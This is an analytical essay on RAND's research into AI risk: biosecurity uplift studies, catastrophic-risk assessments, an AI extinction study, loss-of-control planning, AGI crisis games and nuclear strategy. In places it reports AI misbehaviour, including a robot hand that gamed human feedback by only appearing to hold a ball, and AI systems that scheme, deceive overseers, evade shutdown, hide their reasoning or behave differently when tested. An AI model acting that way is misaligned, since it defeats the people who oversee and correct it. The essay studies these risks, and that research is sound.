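### The argument over tacit knowledge

Other researchers at RAND were soon more pessimistic. In late 2024 Greg McKelvey co-wrote *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024), a comment in Nature. He and Roger Brent then wrote *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which RAND published on 31 December 2025. They concluded that models released in 2024 could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon.

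They were arguing against the common view that AI adds little risk. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), for example, concluded that public language models did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with the internet, and that information was only one link in the chain leading to harm. Such assessments rely heavily on the idea that making a weapon requires tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and cannot easily put into words. If so, a chatbot's instructions will not be enough.

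Brent and McKelvey reply that tacit knowledge can be broken into separate capabilities, such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures, and argue that a model can describe each of them in words. Their main example is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian ultranationalist with no scientific training who used material on the internet to teach himself to make explosives. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher's account of their paper, they consider his chemistry more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses.

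They then asked three models, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about a difficult virology task and judged their guidance accurate. They called for tests that cover every capability an attacker would need. In their June 2025 preprint, they added that it might already be too late for such tests to do much good.

The Breivik case is weaker support than it first appears. We can infer little from one success about how many others tried and failed, and he was making explosives, not viruses. He also succeeded in 2011 with the internet alone. If his case shows that determined amateurs don't need a teacher, it also suggests that they don't need a chatbot, which makes the model's contribution harder to establish. The dialogues have the same problem, because Brent and McKelvey did not compare people using the models with people using other sources.

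Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, accepts that scientists who work side by side can put some tacit knowledge into words, but argues that other kinds are harder to articulate. Some of it is unconscious, so an expert cannot explain it. Some belongs to a team and is lost when the team breaks up. She gives the example of a Soviet weapon designed in Russia. A plant in Kazakhstan received samples and extensive protocols but took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff had to work beside the original designers, and then spent three more years adapting the process to local conditions. A beginner also cannot tell when a model's advice is wrong.

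Her evidence on the limits of written instructions is strong, but it comes from state programmes that made weapons in large quantities. A lone attacker might need to master fewer stages, and Brent and McKelvey are concerned with contagious viruses, which spread by themselves.

A laboratory trial offers more direct evidence. In the summer of 2025, METR (RAND's partner in the Canary project) and a group called Active Site recruited 153 novices and randomly assigned them to work with AI or with the internet alone. The participants spent eight weeks on tasks that together modelled a process for working with viruses. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the process, against five in the internet group (6.6 per cent; P = 0.759). The AI group seemed somewhat more likely to get through intermediate steps.

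This counts against the view that a chatbot can replace laboratory experience. It doesn't settle the argument, because so few people finished in either group and Brent and McKelvey were also worried about people who already had some skill. In computer-based tasks, by contrast, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI did better than novices with only the internet, and on some tasks did better than experts.

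### RAND's newer evaluations

RAND has since moved towards testing the models themselves, which is cheaper than organising teams of people. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) had one program grade another's instructions for common laboratory procedures. They found the instructions relevant but warned that the grader's accuracy still needed more rigorous checks.

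*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, June 2026) studied a different route to uplift. Biologists design proteins and predict how viruses will behave using specialised software that normally takes expertise to operate. The researchers asked seven AI agents, models that can browse the web and run programs, to choose and operate such software.

Many of the agents scored near 80 per cent when asked which tool performed a given function, but they did worse when the question described a realistic project. Refusals explain part of that drop, but even the models that answered nearly everything did worse. Most agents could operate the two tools in the study, though not reliably, and giving them more biological detail did not consistently help. Lee and colleagues concluded that agents might lower the expertise barrier and that researchers should test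 the agents' design abilities directly. They did not measure whether people get further with an agent than without one.

Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) then examined the tests themselves in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates both how hard each question is and how able each test-taker is. They found that many questions in biology benchmarks no longer helped distinguish better models from worse ones, as happens when every model answers a question correctly. The recent gains came mostly on hard questions that researchers think are relevant to real danger.

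In August 2026 RAND published a report with nine proposals for preventing an AI-assisted attack. One is to restrict access to the most dangerous biological data to legitimate scientists. Steph Guerra, the report's lead author, told Owens (2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*) that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". The report also treats preparation for epidemics as a form of deterrence, since an attacker gains less from an outbreak that doctors can quickly contain. RAND's nuclear strategists had relied on the threat of retaliation, which would do little to deter a doomsday cult. In September Guerra (2026) argued in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that there was still time to build these defences.

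### Why the conclusions changed

Guerra's view is hard to reconcile with Brent and McKelvey's claim that models from 2024 were already capable enough, so RAND did not simply replace a reassuring position with an alarming one. Brent and McKelvey's paper appeared in a series of expert perspectives, while the red-team study and the 2026 evaluations were research reports.

The 2024 and 2025 conclusions differ mostly because the studies used different methods. Mouton and colleagues asked whether people planned better with a model than without one, while Brent and McKelvey asked whether a model's guidance was accurate. Both conclusions could be true of a model that gives accurate guidance a capable person could find elsewhere. Mouton and colleagues had seen troubling answers in 2023 but discounted them because similar information was already online.

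Better models explain more of the concern in 2026. METR (2026) notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. o3 is newer than the models Brent and McKelvey tested, so its score cannot explain their conclusion, but it makes the 2023 result a poor guide to current models.

The change of authors probably affected which reassurances RAND's researchers challenged. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Guest worked on both the 2024 study and the June 2026 evaluation of agents. To separate the effect of better models from that of a different method, researchers would have to repeat the 2023 experiment with current models and far more than twelve teams.

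## Extinction, loss of control and nuclear war in RAND reports since 2024

While some RAND researchers tested chatbots, others compared the risks of AI with those of asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war. In 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess the most serious dangers of the next 30 years. They gave the job to a research centre that RAND operates for the department. A RAND newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), announced the results on 31 October.

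The department paid for the study, so private gifts do not explain why RAND took it on. RAND's new leadership still contributed to it. In the acknowledgements of *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) thank Matheny for advice, and Alstott, McKelvey and Nevo for introductions to other scholars. They define a global catastrophic risk as the risk of an event that seriously harms or sets back civilisation worldwide, and an existential risk as the risk of human extinction.

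### AI and nuclear war in the 2024 assessment

Geist and Alvin Moon covered nuclear war for the assessment, while Nidhi Kalra and Emily Lathrop covered AI.

| | Nuclear war | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Worst consequences | Hundreds of millions killed directly, billions indirectly | Makes other catastrophes worse; might disempower people |
| Likelihood | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80 per cent | Deeply uncertain |
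| Evidence | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so | Little data and little rigorous modelling |
| Next ten years | Risk probably rising | Risk probably rising, by an unknown amount |

The evidence on nuclear war is better because scientists know what the weapons do. Geist and Moon used that knowledge to argue that existing arsenals could not plausibly kill everyone. The asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs put between 750 and 2,500 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. Burning every city of more than ten million people would put at most about 165 million tonnes there, and less than 10 million on more conservative assumptions. Fallout is also limited. By a 1976 estimate, a one-megaton fission explosion at ground level would spread lethal fallout over about 2,500 square kilometres, so covering all the land on Earth would take some 60,000 of them. The world's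 arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in the late 1980s, but most were far smaller than one megaton.

A government could in principle build an arsenal to kill everyone, but Geist and Moon consider this very unlikely. The assessment's summary table is worded less carefully than their chapter, and lists extinction through ecological damage as a possible result of nuclear war.

Nobody has comparable knowledge of how likely a nuclear war is. The mathematician Martin Hellman put the chance at roughly 1 per cent a year, which compounds to about 54 per cent by 2100. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, nuclear specialists gave an 8 per cent chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, and people with excellent forecasting records gave 4 per cent. The AI chapter also has to rely on surveys. In 2022 the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that the long-run effect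 of advanced AI would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. All of these numbers are largely informed opinion, so there is better evidence about the consequences of nuclear war than about those of an AI catastrophe, but hardly any better evidence about its probability.

Kalra and Lathrop describe AI as amplifying other dangers, because unlike a warhead or a virus, it has no physical effect of its own. It could do this by helping malicious people or by pursuing the wrong goal. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a robot hand to grab a ball by rewarding it whenever a human observer thought it had succeeded. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to hold the ball. This kind of failure is central to AI safety research but did not appear in the two detailed cases in RAND's 2018 study.

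On biological weapons, the chapter cites a worrying answer that a chatbot gave in RAND's red-team study. It omits the study's main finding, that the chatbots gave no measurable help, but warns that the path from knowledge to a working weapon is long.

The chapter dismisses the risk of an AI takeover. It finds "no compelling evidence" that one could happen within 30 years and calls such scenarios "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles". The footnote to the first claim cites an article on AI consciousness and a paper questioning whether language models gain abilities suddenly. Neither gives the claim much support, because an AI system could escape human control without being conscious, and steady progress could produce a dangerous system, as could a sudden jump. The dismissal also fits badly with the chapter's emphasis on deep uncertainty about AI risk, which means that analysts don't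 know, or cannot agree on, which models and probabilities to use. Under that kind of uncertainty, a lack of evidence for a takeover is not a reason to think it unlikely.

Both chapters say that AI could make nuclear war more likely. Geist and Moon spend only a sentence or so on this, noting that several authors, including Geist, think AI could undermine strategic stability. Geist and Moon expect the danger of nuclear war to grow mainly for political reasons, including China's larger arsenal, Russia's isolation and the decay of arms control.

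Kalra and Lathrop go into more detail. They share the 2018 study's worries about faulty advice to leaders and too much faith in AI that tracks missiles, and add that AI might help outsiders break into the systems that control nuclear forces. They consider a machine causing a nuclear explosion by itself the least likely danger.

### Could AI kill everyone?

In May 2025 Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* with Lathrop and Moon. Vermeer, a self-described sceptic, had proposed the project, which he explained in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team's hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count the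 collapse of civilisation as extinction.

They examined three routes, and The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* quotes their verdict on each:

- Nuclear weapons: they found "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction. Even if it could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, some people would probably survive.
- Pathogens: they could not tell whether this was a likely extinction risk, and could not rule it out. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave about 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could revive the species. An AI would therefore also have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.
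- Geoengineering, which here means heating the planet on purpose with very powerful greenhouse gases: they called this "a true extinction threat", but it was unclear to them how AI would help bring it about.

The geoengineering result came close to refuting the hypothesis. It showed that a physical means of extinction exists, but not that AI would make anyone more able to use it. The word "conclusively" also made the hypothesis hard to refute. Even a scenario with a one-in-twenty chance of killing everyone, which most people would consider intolerable, would not refute it. Vermeer and his colleagues doubted that probability estimates were useful for policy, so their study provides little information about how large the risk is.

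They also looked at each route mostly by itself. They acknowledged that a capable attacker might combine several, in which case no single one would need to kill everybody. Survivors of the first disaster would also be more vulnerable to the next, including a natural one.

By their account, an AI would need four things to succeed: the objective of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people so that they helped it and did not notice what it was doing, and the ability to keep running after its human maintainers had died. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He pointed out that developers were already trying to make AI more autonomous and had seen AI capable of scheming and deception.

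The objective is the most debatable of the four conditions. Vermeer wrote that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. But AI safety researchers mostly worry about a system that pursues some other goal and removes people because they are in its way. Such a system might adopt extinction as a means to that goal, which would satisfy the RAND team's condition, but anyone looking for an AI built to hate humanity would miss it.

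### Safety research without a shutdown

Vermeer used these findings to argue for safety research and against shutting down AI development. He thinks the research is worth funding even if AI never threatens extinction, because the same precautions reduce smaller, more certain harms. He also favours fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance, all of which would help protect people regardless of who the attacker was. He argues that a shutdown would give up benefits people care about to avoid a "highly uncertain catastrophe".

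The case for research is strong because it holds under almost any estimate of the risk, but the case against a shutdown depends on whether the benefits of AI outweigh a small chance of extinction. The study of pathogens and warheads could not settle that. Vermeer does not address Matheny's 2007 argument about future generations, and he writes as if stopping meant losing AI's benefits permanently, whereas a pause would only delay them. RAND's 2024 assessment had listed a pause until safety protocols were in place as one possible way to reduce the risk.

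### Extinction after a loss of control

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that works on threats to humanity, objected that the RAND team had looked at the wrong stage, because an AI could take power first and cause extinction later. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. An AI that took power in a similar way could then kill the survivors by any method, over as many years as it needed. The Observatory also saw no reason why an AI far cleverer than the researchers would use only the three routes they had thought of.

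One could reply that RAND asked a narrower question. The report tested whether AI could exterminate humanity with particular tools, and never suggested that anything short of extinction was acceptable.

That is a fair description of the study, but it doesn't justify the advice Vermeer drew from it. Every path to extinction, including the slow ones, matters when deciding whether society should stop developing AI. An AI in secure control would also escape most of the constraints the RAND team relied on. It wouldn't need to hide, and it could keep people alive to maintain its power stations until machines could do the work. On extinction, then, the Observatory's argument is stronger.

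Its example is weaker evidence about how an AI would gain control. The Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and was threatening to bomb more cities. An AI would need some equivalent of that army, such as robots, human followers or control of essential infrastructure. To get it, the AI would need at least two of the abilities on RAND's list, deception and control of physical systems. The dispute therefore depends on how likely a loss of control is, which the extinction report did not study.

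In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, other RAND researchers (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) treated loss of control as an emergency that governments should prepare for, much as they prepare for other disasters. They recommended better protection for model weights and training techniques, and stronger safety cultures at AI companies. This was a marked change from the 2024 assessment, in which Willis and colleagues had left response and recovery out of their plans for AI as "not applicable", on the grounds that nobody knew what form a catastrophe would take.

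### Artificial general intelligence and the crisis games

RAND's work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) also brought loss of control into national security policy. In 2025 Jim Mitre, who directs the Global and Emerging Risks division, and his colleague Joel Predd published a paper on five problems that AGI might create:

- a sudden, decisive new weapon
- a broader shift in the balance of power between countries
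- help for non-experts who want to build weapons of mass destruction
- AI systems that act as independent agents
- instability as countries race to get AGI first

Mitre presented the list to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025, in testimony also called *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). He asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of human programmers.

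The list's concerns about weapons for non-experts and AI systems with agency belong to the AI safety framing, while decisive weapons and unstable races would already have been familiar to deterrence theorists. That September, RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, published a collection of essays on the race, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Its six contributors include specialists in arms control and war and a former OpenAI policy researcher.

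RAND has also returned to one of its oldest methods, the crisis game. In the "Robot Insurgency" scenario, rogue AI agents launch a global cyberattack, and the players, acting as the president's most senior security advisers, must work out what is happening and recommend a response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the game. Vermeer and Predd co-wrote it, so a self-described sceptic about extinction was helping to prepare officials for AI that had escaped human control. This is consistent with scepticism about extinction, since such an attack could do enormous damage and still leave nearly everyone alive.

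*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet ministers facing a crisis involving AI. The UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, helped develop the exercises.

The largest set of games dealt with the economy. In November 2026, Shenk, Girven and colleagues (2026), in another *Infinite Potential* report, drew together 26 games RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly and overwhelm existing safety nets. The report concludes that the disruption "could outpace every tool the government currently has to respond", though it still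 calls AGI hypothetical. RAND paid for the report from its own resources, including unrestricted gifts.

Twenty-six games are a better basis for generalising than the three workshops of 2017, but the players' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because RAND wrote the scenarios and assumed in them that AGI would arrive and cause a crisis. The games can show officials in advance which laws, plans or powers they would lack in such a crisis, but they are not evidence that mass unemployment or a machine revolt is likely.

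### RAND's nuclear work after 2018

Geist kept working on nuclear strategy after the 2018 study and published a book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, in 2023. The 2024 assessment draws on it to warn that armed forces using AI extensively to deceive each other could feed an arms race and destroy the trust that a lasting peace depends on.

In 2018, RAND had described deception more favorably, as a way for countries to hide their missile launchers. Deception could both help and harm stability. A country that is sure its launchers are hidden has less reason to fire first, which improves first-strike stability. But its rival can no longer tell how many launchers it has and may build more weapons to be safe, which harms arms race stability.

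RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) has since advised the American armed forces to look for ways to use AI that would exploit deception, large numbers of weapons, delegated command and resistance to cyberattack. This may be good advice for a conventional war, but against a nuclear power it carries the danger that Geist described. Forces that are good at misleading an enemy about tanks and ships may also leave it less certain about a nuclear attack.

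RAND now often treats nuclear stability as one subject among several. *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), a book chapter, covers both the race for AGI and escalation between armed forces that use AI, and argues that strategic stability requires reducing the dangers of both. In *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) set out a research agenda that covers nuclear weapons alongside the other weapons of mass destruction and includes deterrence and crisis management.

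Geist has moved towards studying AI as a source of danger in its own right. In June 2026 RAND posted Geist, Meyer and colleagues' *The Ecology of AI Risk* (2026), which Moon also co-wrote. It uses models that ecologists apply to populations and ecosystems, and derives three indicators for assessing the risk from AI. This work is reminiscent of Geist's 2015 worry that an AI's goals would drift towards survival and reproduction. But the paper is about the risk from applications of AI, and does not suggest that he has accepted Bostrom's view of superintelligence.

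Other institutes have also kept studying the older question of AI and nuclear war. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports on a February 2026 roundtable. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026), Scharre and Depp revisited their 2024 argument that bringing AI into the nuclear chain of command offers opportunities as well as risks.

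### Loss of control at another security institute

Like RAND, the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, has taken up loss of control. Its *AI Loss of Control Risk*, published in February 2026, borrows the intelligence agencies' practice of watching for agreed warning signs. The signs include AI systems getting around attempts to shut them down, hiding their reasoning and behaving differently when tested.

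The framework has five warning levels. At level 0, nobody has seen any of the signs. At level 1, they have appeared only in research or controlled tests. At level 2, there have been isolated incidents in systems in use, or several research findings that point to the same sign. Vermeer's remark that developers had already seen scheming and deception would put the world at least at level 1.

The Institute for Security and Technology took up this subject without Matheny as its president, which makes it harder to attribute RAND's interest to one man's beliefs. But its report came out months after Somani and colleagues published theirs, and RAND's example may have encouraged others. Comparing RAND with institutes that took up loss of control before 2022 would better test how much Matheny's arrival mattered.
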